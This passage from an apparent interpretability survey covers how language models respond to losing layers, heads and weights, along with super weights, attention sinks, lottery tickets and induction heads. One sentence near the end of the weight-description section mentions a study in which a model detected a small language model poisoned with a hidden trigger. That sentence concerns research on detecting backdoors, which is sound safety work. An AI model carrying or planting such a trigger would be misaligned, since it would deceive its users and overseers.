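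Suppose a layer adds (0, 1) to the stream. The score is 0.29 if the stream was (1, 0), but only 0.005 if it was (10, 0). The stream grows as layers add to it. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) found that the stream in Llama 3.1 70B grew rapidly, while the layers' outputs grew more slowly. Late layers therefore tend to get low scores, even though a small change of direction can still determine whether the model predicts "is" or "are".

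A more direct method is to remove each layer in turn and measure the rise in loss. The two methods can give very different results. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, removed blocks of adjacent layers from seven models, choosing some blocks by how similar the layers' representations were. In the Pythia models, removing blocks of similar layers usually raised the loss only slightly. In Amber-7B, removing the most similar pair raised the perplexity (the exponential of the loss) from 11.0 to 55.7, while removing the least similar pair raised it to only 26.9.

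Whether two layers count as interchangeable depends on the test. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) compared copying one layer's weights over another's with swapping the two layers' positions. In Qwen3-8B, removing layers chosen by the copying test did several times more damage than removing layers chosen by the swapping test. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two tests worked about equally well.

### Multiple choice survives while long reasoning fails

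The first results suggested that models could do without a surprising number of layers. *ShortGPT* reported that models kept about 90% of their performance after losing about 25% of their weights. According to Csordás and colleagues, *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024) removed half the layers with little effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Performance on mathematics suffered, however, and later work has shown that this exception is important.

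*On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (Shrestha, Shrestha et al., 2026) removed a quarter of the layers from several models and then fine-tuned them on answers written by the intact models. Llama 3.1 8B recovered about 90% of its original score on multiple-choice tests but only 63% on tasks where it had to write an answer. Fine-tuning directly on school maths problems did not close the gap either. Llama solved 79.3% of these problems before pruning, 0.9% after pruning and 51.5% after fine-tuning.

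One possible explanation is that errors accumulate in long answers. Suppose an answer takes 500 steps and one wrong step ruins it. A model that gets 99.9% of steps right succeeds 61% of the time, but one that gets 99% right succeeds less than 1% of the time. On multiple-choice questions, which take only one step, the two models' scores would barely differ.

Accumulation can't be the whole explanation, because pruned models also fail at single steps. Shrestha and colleagues asked models questions like "What is (7 + 5) - 6?" and checked only the first token of the answer. Average accuracy fell from 72.5% to 29% after pruning and recovered to 51.1% after fine-tuning. When they removed one layer at a time, some removals made little difference, while others sharply reduced performance in maths or coding. Removing layer 23 of a Qwen model, for instance, led to many more unbalanced parentheses.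 The critical layers differed between models, and removing layers affected news summarisation much less than maths or code.

Models that reason at length are even more fragile. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-8B between 512 and 8,192 tokens to think about hard maths and science problems. With one layer removed, the model still mostly benefited from more thinking. With two or three removed, its accuracy fell sharply and extra thinking no longer helped much. Losing one layer substantially impaired another model, s1.1-7B, whose output often repeated the same deduction or the same expressions of doubt. Fine-tuning on up to 10,000 examples did not restore the benefit of longer thinking, though the researchers say that retraining on a much larger scale might.

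Pruned models may still have knowledge that they no longer express. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) deleted half of Qwen3-8B's individual weights. This is a different kind of pruning, but it leads to a similar pattern. They tested questions that the intact model could answer both freely and in multiple-choice form. The pruned model needed to see the options to answer 12% of these questions in English and 50% in Bengali. In these cases, the correct first token typically ranked third or fourth, close behind the token the model chose.

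### How much of their depth models use

A model that can lose a quarter of its layers and still pass an exam may never have used them much. Csordás and colleagues tested this by skipping one layer of Llama 3.1 70B at a time. Layers in the second half had little influence on what later layers computed. The researchers also skipped layers for only the earlier part of a text, and found that the model hardly needed the results of most second-half layers for later tokens.

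Skipping these layers still changed the prediction of the current token about as much as skipping earlier layers did. They seem to refine the next token's probabilities without producing intermediate results that the model reuses. This could explain why removing them lowers multiple-choice scores so little. Rough probabilities may be enough to pick the best of four options, but not to rank the right token first in the whole vocabulary.

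*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar process of guessing and refining. Early layers tend to predict common tokens, and later layers replace them with tokens that fit the context. When a model recalls a fact several tokens long, the first token needs more layers than the rest.

Csordás and colleagues found no sign that models use more layers for harder maths problems or for questions that require more facts. They also compared Qwen models with 1.5 and 14 billion weights. Activations in the smaller model best predicted those at the same relative depth in the larger one, as if the larger model spread the same computation over more layers.

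*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) found that the share of layers doing more than refinement stays about the same in Qwen models from 1.5 to 32 billion weights, and that training a model to reason at length does not increase it. But the share depends heavily on the measure. For one 32-billion-weight model on school maths problems, three measures gave 73%, 92% and 95%. Even a single measure can vary widely between problem sets, giving 7% on school problems and 89% on competition problems for a small reasoning model. The researchers acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable, so a claim like "the model uses 70% of its depth" means little unless the measure is given.

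Alternatively, many layers may make similar corrections whose noise averages out, so that each layer helps a little and no single one is essential. If $n$ layers each contribute an independent estimate, the squared error of their average falls in proportion to $1/n$. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) finds that the part of the loss due to limited depth falls roughly as $1/n$. It considers averaging the best explanation but cannot rule out others.

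Kim and Lim provide the best evidence that layers do more than this. They measured what layers compute only when they work together. If $g_i(h)$ is what layer $i$ adds to a stream vector $h$, the joint part for layer $i$ and a later layer $j$ is

$$\delta_{ij}(h)=g_j\big(h+g_i(h)\big)-g_j(h).$$

Suppose the later layer raises the logit of "are" by 3 when the earlier one has marked the subject as plural, and by 0.5 when the earlier one is missing. The joint part is then 2.5. For larger groups, the researchers also subtracted everything smaller groups could explain.

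The joint part grew during training in all seven models. For groups of six adjacent layers in Pythia-6.9B, it rose from about 2% to 140% of the size of the output of the group's last layer. It can exceed 100% because it may point in a different direction from the rest of that output. In all 35 comparisons, removing the joint part did more damage than removing a random vector of the same size. For groups of three layers in Pythia-6.9B, removing the joint part multiplied perplexity by 809, while removing the random vector multiplied it by 2. In the same comparison in Amber-7B, the factors were 1.8 and 1.05.

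These results conflict less with those of Csordás and colleagues than they first appear to. In the smallest Pythia model, the joint computation was concentrated in the earlier layers, while Csordás and colleagues found mainly the later layers to be independent of each other. As far as these studies show, nobody has yet made both measurements on the same large model.

### Attention layers are cheaper to lose than MLPs

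One can also remove only the attention or only the MLP from a layer. Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, summarise earlier results from He and others, who averaged accuracy over several tasks:

| Model | Intact | Without 8 attention layers | Without 8 MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 70.3% | 69.7% | 53.4% |
| Llama | 68.2% | 68.1% | 61.9% |

In another study they cite, Mistral's MMLU score fell from over 60% to less than 30% after losing four MLPs, but stayed above 60% after losing twelve attention layers. The comparison favours removing attention layers, because MLPs hold most of the weights and removing one deletes far more of the model. The result is still useful because attention is the most demanding part of the model to run when a text is long.

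Accuracy alone can be a misleading measure of how removing layers affects a model. Tropeano and colleagues removed up to 16 attention layers from five models and found that the models' confidence often became a worse guide to whether they were right, sometimes with little change in accuracy. Removing one attention layer from Llama 2 raised its score on a film-review test from 62% to 78%, but the layer presumably hadn't been making the model worse at understanding reviews.

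The effect of removing experts from a mixture-of-experts model can depend heavily on the layer's depth. OLMoE sends each token to eight experts in every layer. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) reports that removing seven of these eight in one early or middle layer raised the loss by less than 0.083 nats on average. In the last layer, removing two raised it by 0.155, and removing seven raised it by 0.431.

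### Heads that retrieve from long texts

Many attention heads put most of their attention on the first token of the text, whatever that token is. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that removing these heads changes accuracy very little. They are most common in deeper layers, which fits the argument in *High-Layer Attention Pruning with Rescaling* (2025) that heads in deeper layers matter less.

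A small group of other heads matters a great deal when a model has to find something in a long text. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) identified these retrieval heads by hiding a sentence in a long irrelevant text and asking about it. A head copies a token if it attends most strongly to that token in the hidden sentence while the model is writing it in the answer. As *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) explains, the score of a head is

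$$\text{retrieval score}=\frac{\text{tokens of the hidden sentence that the head copies}}{\text{all tokens of the hidden sentence}}.$$

A head that copies six tokens of a ten-token sentence scores 0.6.

Models fine-tuned for chat or longer texts use the same retrieval heads as the model they came from. The 2024 study also uses these heads to explain why some memory-saving methods cause factual errors. These methods discard most of the stored information about earlier tokens, so the retrieval heads can no longer reach it.

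The number of retrieval heads depends on the definition. *DySCO* (2026) uses the copying test and reports that less than 5% of all heads qualify. Another method, DuoAttention, learns during training which heads need the whole text. *PRISM* (2026) reports that it identifies about 25% to 50% of heads, depending on the type of attention. The copying test is stricter and can miss heads that find relevant passages by their meaning. DuoAttention is also limited, because its artificial training texts require only simple recall (*Cache Me If You Can*, 2025).

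Removing single heads has less consistent effects. *SEAL* (2025) removed one head at a time from a model with 7 billion weights and tested how well the model found numbers in a long text. Removing some heads changed accuracy by around 20% or more, with increases in some cases and decreases in others. A head whose removal improves retrieval may be useful on other texts but interfere with this task.

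### Training without a part

Normalization is a good example of a part that looks indispensable until somebody trains a model without it. Its rescaling of the stream keeps extreme values under control. *Transformers without Normalization* (2025) replaces every normalization layer with

$$\mathrm{DyT}(x)=\gamma\tanh(\alpha x)+\beta,$$

where training sets $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$. The function tanh leaves small numbers almost unchanged and squeezes large ones towards 1 or −1. With $\alpha=1$, for example, 0.1 stays at about 0.1, while 3 and 30 both become roughly 1. Unlike normalization, it handles each number separately, without computing any averages over the vector.

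*Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) reports that this replacement performs as well as normalization, and presents a similar function that performs better on images, speech and DNA. So transformers may need something that limits extreme values, but it doesn't have to be normalization. This doesn't mean normalization can be deleted from a finished model, whose other weights were trained with its rescaling.

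Attention is harder to replace completely. In *Pay Attention to MLPs*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2021) trained a model called gMLP that moves information between positions using fixed weights. Attention can connect the word "are" to its subject wherever the subject appears, but gMLP connects the fifth position to the second in the same way for every text. gMLP predicted missing words as well as a transformer did. It was worse on some later tasks, though making it substantially larger could close the gap. These models filled in blanks in given texts, so the result is weak evidence about how well they would copy from a long document while writing.

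Current hybrid models take a more moderate approach by keeping full attention in some layers. Qwen3-Next, for instance, uses it in only a quarter of its layers, and the others keep a fixed-size running summary of the text. Such a summary can't hold every detail of an arbitrarily long text, so exact recall presumably depends on the full-attention layers. This fits the finding that only some heads in ordinary models need access to the whole text.

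A model can also learn to track position without explicit position encoding, at least in principle, if each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. A head that attends equally to all tokens so far gives the first token a weight of 1/10 at position 10 and 1/100 at position 100. If the head copies a signal that only the first token carries, later layers can work out the position from the signal's strength. The same dilution caused errors in the bracket circuit in OpenAI's sparse model. Position encoding is therefore another case of a function that can move to a different part of the model.

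### Redundant or idle

A model may be able to lose a layer because the layer does nothing, or because other layers can do the same thing. The second is true of the later MLPs in GPT-2 small on the sentences about Mary and John, since the model can lose any one of them but not all of them.

Removing parts both separately and together helps distinguish these cases. The numbers below are invented rises in loss:

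| Without A | Without B | Without both | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Both are idle on these texts |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.60 | Each can cover for the other |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | They do separate jobs |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.35 | They are steps in the same job |

In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) found the second pattern in small four-layer models trained to sort numbers. Removing certain heads one at a time lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points, while removing them together lowered it by 43.8. Ye describes this as 14 times more damage than expected, but that compares the joint effect with the average effect of removing one head. Each model had about three or four such heads, so the joint effect was perhaps four times the sum of the separate effects, which is still clear evidence that the heads were not idle.

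*Accordion* (2026) reports a result closer to the last pattern, in a model that runs some of its layers twice. Skipping the second pass of three adjacent layers together had only 15% to 33% of the effect expected from adding up their separate effects. For layers spaced further apart, the joint effect was almost exactly the sum. The study notes that this does not identify the mechanism. Adjacent layers might be steps in one computation, or they might partly cancel each other. Self-repair after a removal also makes these effects harder to interpret, though *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that some of the apparent repair comes from heads that were already opposing the removed ones.

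To decide whether a layer is redundant or idle, researchers should remove it together with each layer that might compensate for its loss, and compare the damage with that from removing the other layer alone. If removing both does more damage, the first layer was not idle. The tests should include long reasoning and retrieval, because a layer can be idle on multiple-choice questions but essential for other tasks. They also need a control like Kim and Lim's random vectors, since removing several layers can put the residual stream in a state unlike any that the remaining layers processed in training.

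The experiment can more easily prove that a layer does something than that it does nothing. A model with 32 layers has only 496 pairs of layers to test, but more than four billion possible combinations. A search for the most damaging combinations, like the one in VPD, could cover more of them than random testing. If that search found no combination in which the layer mattered, across a wide range of texts, the better explanation would be that the layer does nothing.

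## Which individual weights matter, and whether they can be described

Experiments that remove weights, the smallest removable parts of a language model, seem to conflict. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) cites earlier research in which pretrained transformers could lose 30% to 50% of their weights without retraining, which suggests that importance is spread over many weights that can partly replace each other. But in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024), Yu, Wang and colleagues deleted one particular weight out of about seven billion in Llama-7B, and the model wrote gibberish. If a few weights matter far more than the rest, they would be a natural place to start explaining a model.

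### Scoring weights for pruning

Nobody can test every combination of weights, so most pruning methods score each weight and delete the lowest-scoring ones. The simplest score is magnitude, the weight's absolute value, but it doesn't measure how sensitive the model is to each weight.

Optimal Brain Damage, a method from 1989, estimates how much the loss would rise. If a weight changes by $\delta$, the loss changes by about

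$$\Delta L\approx g\,\delta+\tfrac12 h\,\delta^2,$$

where $g$ is the gradient and $h$ is the curvature, which measures how quickly the gradient changes. At the end of training $g$ is close to 0. Deleting a weight $w$ means changing it by $-w$, so the score is

$$\Delta L\approx\tfrac12 h\,w^2 .$$

A weight of 2 with a curvature of 0.01 scores 0.02, while a weight of 0.1 with a curvature of 10 scores 0.05. The smaller weight matters more, but magnitude pruning would delete it first. The effectiveness score that Turner and colleagues used for virtual weights is similar. The curvature-based estimate is reliable only for small changes, and it assumes each weight is the only one deleted.

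Curvature takes a lot of compute to estimate for billions of weights. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* introduced a cheaper score called Wanda, which multiplies a weight's size by the size of the input it reads:

$$S_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\,\lVert X_j\rVert .$$

Here $\lVert X_j\rVert$ is the size of input $j$ over a sample of text. A weight of 0.5 on an input of size 2 scores 1, and a weight of 0.1 on an input of size 50 scores 5.

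Wanda is Optimal Brain Damage applied to one layer's output instead of the model's loss. Deleting $W_{ij}$ changes output $i$ by $W_{ij}x_j$ on each token, so the squared error over the sample is $W_{ij}^2\lVert X_j\rVert^2$, the square of the Wanda score. This equals half the curvature of that error times the weight squared, which is the Optimal Brain Damage formula. However, the Wanda score does not account for whether later layers use the output.

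### How much current models can lose

Unstructured pruning deletes individual weights anywhere in a matrix. Structured pruning deletes whole neurons, heads or layers, which usually does more damage but makes the model faster on ordinary chips. *Prune, Update and Trim* (2026) reports the perplexity of three Qwen3 models on Wikipedia text after structured pruning with its own method:

| Model | Intact | 25% removed | 37.5% removed |
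|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 9.7 | 13.5 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.6 | 10.6 | 13.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.6 | 9.1 | 11.0 |

The choice of which parts to remove matters a great deal. In the study, removing a quarter of Qwen3-8B by instead skipping the layers with the lowest ShortGPT scores raised perplexity to 38.6.

Larger models also lose less accuracy when pruned. In *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026), the average score of Qwen3-32B fell from 72.1% to 71.1% after 20% of its weights were removed, and to 66.5% after half were removed. Qwen3-4B fell from 65.4% to 63.0% and 47.6% at the same two levels. These averages probably understate the damage, because most such tests are multiple choice, and pruned models are better at choosing answers than at writing their own.

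Small models can fail even under unstructured pruning. *UniPruning* (2025) reports that deleting 60% of the weights with Wanda gave a perplexity of 262 for Llama-3.2-1B and 66 for Llama-3.2-3B. Subramanian and colleagues measured about 12 and 9.5 for the intact models, though the two studies may have calculated perplexity differently. So although current models have many dispensable weights, small models have fewer.

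### The lottery ticket hypothesis

A model that can lose half its weights after training might not have needed them during training either. Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed in 2018 that a network with random starting weights already contains a much smaller network that could learn the task equally well by itself. They called it a winning ticket and looked for it as follows:

1. Save the random starting weights and train the whole network.
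2. Delete the smallest weights, for example 20% of them.
3. Set the remaining weights back to their saved values and train again.
4. Repeat until the smaller network no longer matches the original.

"The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis" reports "winning tickets" in small image-recognition networks. These are subnetworks that can be trained alone to about the same accuracy as the full network, and they had less than a fifth of the original weights. With new random starting values, the same subnetworks learned more slowly and ended up less accurate. Their performance therefore depended on the combination of connections and starting values.

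The procedure failed in larger networks until researchers changed the third step. They reset the remaining weights to their values from early in training, rather than to their initial values, which is called rewinding. This weakens the hypothesis, because a ticket that works only after rewinding depends on something the whole network learned in its first training steps and was not simply present in the random weights.

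Evidence for language models is more limited. In 2020, researchers found tickets in BERT that matched the full model on particular tasks with 40% to 90% of the weights removed, but these tickets started from pretrained values. The result therefore doesn't show that a ticket could have been pretrained alone, only that it can be fine-tuned after the full model is pretrained. Testing whether it could have been takes a lot of compute, because removing 20% of the remaining weights per round takes ten rounds to get down to 11%, and each round is a complete training run. Subramanian and colleagues also cite the finding that simple magnitude pruning does as well as lottery ticket methods when removing 30% to 50% of the weights. So in this range, the search for tickets has not found a set of weights clearly better than the largest ones.

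### Deleting one weight out of seven billion

Yu and colleagues call a weight a super weight if deleting it alone destroys the model's ability to write. To find one, they run the model on a single prompt and record what goes into and comes out of each MLP's output matrix. If $a_k$ is the activation of neuron $k$, the MLP adds

$$y_j=\sum_k W_{jk}\,a_k$$

to coordinate $j$ of the residual stream. When one neuron and one output coordinate in the same layer are both enormous, the product $W_{jk}a_k$ probably accounts for nearly all of $y_j$, so $W_{jk}$ is the candidate. In Llama-7B, it connects neuron 7003 in the third layer to coordinate 3968 of the stream. The researchers delete it and search again until the extreme values have mostly gone.

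The table shows the effect on Llama-7B's average accuracy over seven tests and its perplexity on Wikipedia text.

| Version of the model | Accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| Without the 7,000 largest other weights | 69.2% | 6.08 |
| Without the super weight | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| Without the super weight, but with the extreme value restored | 50.1% | 721 |

Some of the 7,000 other weights are larger than the super weight, so sorting by size would not have singled it out. Wanda should give it a very high score because its input neuron is also extremely active.

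The models that Yu and colleagues list have between one and six super weights, all in MLP output matrices and mostly in early layers. Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions did not move them. Given the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", Llama-7B normally gives "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, the most likely next word is "the", at 9.0%. Across 500 prompts, deleting the super weight roughly doubled the probability of "the" and made commas about ten times as likely.

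Subramanian and colleagues deleted super weights from five models and confirmed the collapse in all of them. In OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, although accuracy on a multiple-choice science test fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. They then deleted the two largest weights from the MLP output matrices of five other models and found no effect. They conclude that super weights are not universal, but this test can't show that, because they chose the weights by size instead of looking for extreme activations. Deleting the largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B had no effect even though they are bigger than those in OLMo-1B.

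In one experiment, fine-tuning only the 4,096 largest weights in OLMo-1B lowered its accuracy from 60.7% to 26.3%, about what guessing would give. Fine-tuning 4,096 random weights in the MLP output matrices instead raised it to 64.2%. The random version was run only once, and nearly all of the 4,096 largest weights were merely large, not super weights in the original sense. Still, the result suggests that changing the weights a model depends on can be a bad way to fine-tune it.

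### Massive activations and attention sinks

The extreme value that a super weight writes is an example of a massive activation, a number in the residual stream that can be thousands of times larger than a typical one. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how these numbers arise in Llama and Qwen models. They appear on only a few tokens, mainly the first token of a text and punctuation. For the first token, the process has four steps:

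1. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention treats it in much the same way in every text. This moves its vector towards one particular direction.
2. In one or two early layers, an MLP neuron's gate weights and input weights both read this direction. A gated neuron multiplies its two readings, so doubling both makes it four times as active. Unusually large output weights then write the result to a few coordinates of the stream.
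3. Later layers add much smaller numbers to these coordinates, so the huge values remain until a layer near the end cancels them.
4. Before each attention layer, normalization divides the vector by its overall size, which leaves almost nothing of the other coordinates.

Suppose two tokens have the vectors (1000, 3, −2, 1) and (1000, −1, 4, 2). Normalization turns both into approximately (2, 0, 0, 0), so attention heads receive nearly the same input for either token. A head can learn to attend to this constant vector, called an attention sink, when nothing else is relevant. Heads that mostly attend to the first token are doing this.

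In this account, the super weight is one of the large output weights in the second step. The account does not explain all the effects of deleting that weight. When Yu and colleagues restored the massive activation by hand, the model regained only about 42% of the lost accuracy, and its perplexity was still more than 100 times the original.

Sun and colleagues also trained models with 7 billion weights from scratch to see whether any of this is necessary. The sink ratio measures how common attention sinks are.

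| Training variant | Perplexity | Largest activation | Sink ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 3,818 | 46.0% |
| Extra normalization after each attention layer and MLP | 9.8 | 520 | 44.7% |
| A tanh function instead of normalization | 10.0 | 153 | 61.0% |
| Attention with adjustable gates | 10.0 | 202 | 4.5% |

Models can therefore work without massive activations, and even without most attention sinks, if they are trained that way. The gates can reduce a head's output directly, so the head no longer needs a harmless token to attend to. A standard model has no such gates, and its other weights have adjusted to the massive activation.

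### Why training produces them

These experiments don't explain why standard training makes the activations so large. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) proposes that large activations keep training stable. Many later tokens attend to the first one, so it receives gradients from all of them. Normalization divides the gradient by the size of the token's vector, so a larger vector makes the total gradient smaller.

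In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) found support for this. When they removed large coordinates one at a time, the gradient rose as the vector shrank, and the product of the gradient and the vector's size stayed nearly constant. But removing the most extreme coordinate changed the vector's size by only about 5% in their small model. The gradient seems to depend on the combined size of all the large coordinates.

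Which coordinates become large is partly a matter of chance. Three training runs of Pythia-410m with different random seeds had no overlap in their three largest coordinates, so a coordinate's position does not indicate its function. In one run, the final top three were already in place after about 4,000 of 143,000 steps. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, limits how large the activations grow. Their peak was roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay, so making the decay four times as strong would roughly halve the peak.

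### Super weights in newer models

Many newer models are mixtures of experts. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, found that a few experts produce all the massive activations. Qwen3-30B-A3B has three such experts out of 6,144. Deleting them lowered its score on school maths problems from 89.6% to 42.4%, while deleting random experts made no difference. DeepSeek-R1 has ten. Without them, its perplexity rose only from 3.33 to 5.18, but its score on a set of harder maths problems fell from 97.6% to 4%. Perplexity can therefore fail to reflect most of the damage to a model that reasons at length.

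Wesel (2025), in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, looked for single weights inside the experts of several such models. Only Qwen3 stopped writing coherent text, after losing one weight in each of the three experts that Su and colleagues had identified. Wesel suggested that Qwen3's experts are more specialised because of how its training balances the load between them, but did not test this. The other models also had extreme activations, which sometimes remained after Wesel removed the suspected weights, so the search may have missed their source.

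There is less evidence for current dense models. Sun and colleagues found massive activations in Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, but this doesn't show that either model depends on a single weight. *A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions* (Ding, 2026) found that a few isolated weights grew very large as Pythia models trained, but size alone doesn't identify a super weight. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (Qin et al., 2026) reports that switching off 3 to 10 units, nearly all in MLP output matrices, can destroy a model's language ability. Extreme dependence on a few parts is clearly common, but it is uncertain how often a model depends this much on a single weight.

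### Describing when a weight matters

In July 2026, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim sampled nonzero MLP weights, rather than looking for the most important ones, and tried to describe when each one matters across all the text a model might see. They studied OpenAI's sparse model of Python code, a sparse and a dense model that Drori had trained on children's stories, and Pythia-70m, a small dense model.

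They set each weight to zero in turn and recorded how much the model's prediction changed at every token. They then gave a language model the passages that accounted for 90% of the total change, and it wrote up to 100 short Python functions that might pick out the affected tokens. One function returns true for the words "import" and "from".

To test a function $f$, the researchers deleted the weight everywhere except where $f$ is true, and then everywhere except where $f$ is false. If $L_0$ is the original loss, $L_\varnothing$ the loss without the weight, and $L_f$ and $L_{\neg f}$ the losses in these two tests,

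$$\text{recovery}=\frac{L_\varnothing-L_f}{L_\varnothing-L_0},\qquad \text{inverse}=\frac{L_\varnothing-L_{\neg f}}{L_\varnothing-L_0}.$$

Suppose deleting a weight raises the loss from 2.3400 to 2.3410. Restoring it only on tokens where the function is true lowers the loss to 2.3402, so the recovery is 0.8. Restoring it only on tokens where the function is false lowers the loss to 2.3409, so the inverse is 0.1. A description passes if its recovery is at least 0.75, its inverse is at most 0.25, and the function is true on no more than half of all tokens.

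A function can pass by fitting chance patterns in the text it was written for, so the researchers retested each function on new text, and then on ten more samples. In the strictest test, a function's average score had to be reliably high across all ten.

| Model | Same text | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
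| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The abstract gives a range of 12% to 31% for the sparse models, which matches none of these columns. The last column is the most trustworthy, and the best comparison is between Drori's two models, which share an architecture and training text. Sparse training makes a larger share of the nonzero weights describable (9.6%, compared with 1.5% in the dense model), but not necessarily a larger number, because the dense model has about 50 times as many nonzero weights.

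In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects on the loss passed the strictest test. A weight's description can also be more precise than a neuron's label. For example, one neuron in OpenAI's model responds to numbers, and its nine nonzero input weights have separate descriptions, such as one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

Using a different language model to write the functions changed the pass rates by up to 30 percentage points, though the ranking of the four models stayed the same. The functions can test for particular tokens but not for meaning, such as whether a phrase refers to a person, so some weights may do something simple that this method can't express.

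### Vital weights and describable weights

A super weight would almost certainly fail this test, because it affects predictions on almost every token and the test excludes functions that are true on more than half of all tokens. That rule is sensible, since "always" would otherwise pass for every weight, but it means this method may be worst at describing the weights whose removal does the most damage. The weight for "import" and "from" has an almost perfect description, yet deleting it changes the loss by only 0.0004.

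Researchers could know exactly when a weight matters and still not know what it computes. Deleting super weights only showed researchers where to look. Most of what they know about the function of these weights comes from following the massive activation through the model, as Sun and colleagues did. A super weight helps maintain a constant signal that the rest of the model relies on. It does not contain the model's knowledge of words or facts, although the model can hardly use that knowledge without it.

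Language models may eventually be able to read weights directly. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) showed GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 the raw weights of small networks that play simple games, and both models named the right game every time. But for networks trained on three new games, Astra mostly worked out where things were on the board, which a picture of the first layer's weights also shows, and missed how the games work. In 10 out of 10 attempts, it also picked out a small language model that someone had poisoned during training, but it never found the phrase that triggers the bad behaviour or described the behaviour itself.

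## What training reveals about the origin of functional structure

Training changes a model's weights in many thousands of small steps, and researchers can save copies of the model along the way. Some hope that units that are hard to see in the finished weights will be easier to identify as they form. A part that appears just as the model gains an ability is an obvious candidate for the cause, but many things change at once, so the timing could be misleading. Researchers can also change the training data or architecture to find out what a unit needs to form.

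### How an induction head copies

The best-studied example is the induction head, an attention head that continues "Aunt" with "Sally" if the text has mentioned Aunt Sally before. Suppose a text contains the words "red fox blue red". If the pattern repeats, the next word is "fox". Two heads in different layers work together to predict it:

1. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token to the next position. The position of "fox" now also carries the information that "red" came before it.
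2. At the second "red", the induction head looks for a position that came after "red". It attends to "fox" and raises the logit of "fox".

The rule works for any pair of tokens, including random ones, so it doesn't depend on memorised phrases. An ordinary model with one attention layer can't implement it, because no earlier layer has marked "fox" as coming after "red".

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied 34 transformers during training. They measured in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to predict later text, by how much lower the loss was on the 500th token than on the 50th. The difference rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models never formed induction heads and never became much better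 at in-context learning.

The models also began to make a new kind of mistake, as one would expect if they had started copying earlier text. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, they became better at completing "The Dursleys" when the name came up again, but worse at predicting "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

The timing alone doesn't prove that induction heads caused the improvement. Olsson and colleagues point out that the models might have learned at this stage how to combine layers in general, which would make induction heads and other mechanisms possible at the same time. They therefore changed the architecture so that each head could mix a token's key with the previous token's key:

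$$k'_j=\sigma(\alpha)\,k_j+\big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1}.$$

Training sets $\alpha$, and $\sigma(\alpha)$ lies between 0 and 1. This change makes the earlier head unnecessary, so one layer is enough. With the change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it sooner than they had without it. In small models without MLPs, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. The team had no ablations for its largest models and describes its evidence for them as mainly correlational.

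### Later tests of the link

In-context learning can be measured by the difference in loss between early and late tokens, or by few-shot accuracy. In a few-shot task, the prompt gives several examples, such as English words with their French translations, and the model has to continue the pattern. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) found that few-shot accuracy depends more on function-vector heads than on induction heads. The output of function-vector heads gives later layers information about which task the examples show. The heads that scored highest as function-vector heads were mostly different from those that scored highest as induction heads. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same division in three models. Removing function-vector heads hurt performance more on 19 few-shot tasks, while removing induction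 heads did more harm to in-context learning as measured by the loss difference, which Olsson and colleagues had used.

Induction heads don't do all the copying. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) identified other heads that copy whole words rather than single tokens and also help translate words. Removing the ordinary induction heads made models paraphrase text they would otherwise have copied exactly. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) removed the strongest induction head from several small models and compared the damage with that from removing random heads. The effect on copying was clear in three models but weak in the GPT-2 family. Removing the MLP in the same layer did at least as much damage.

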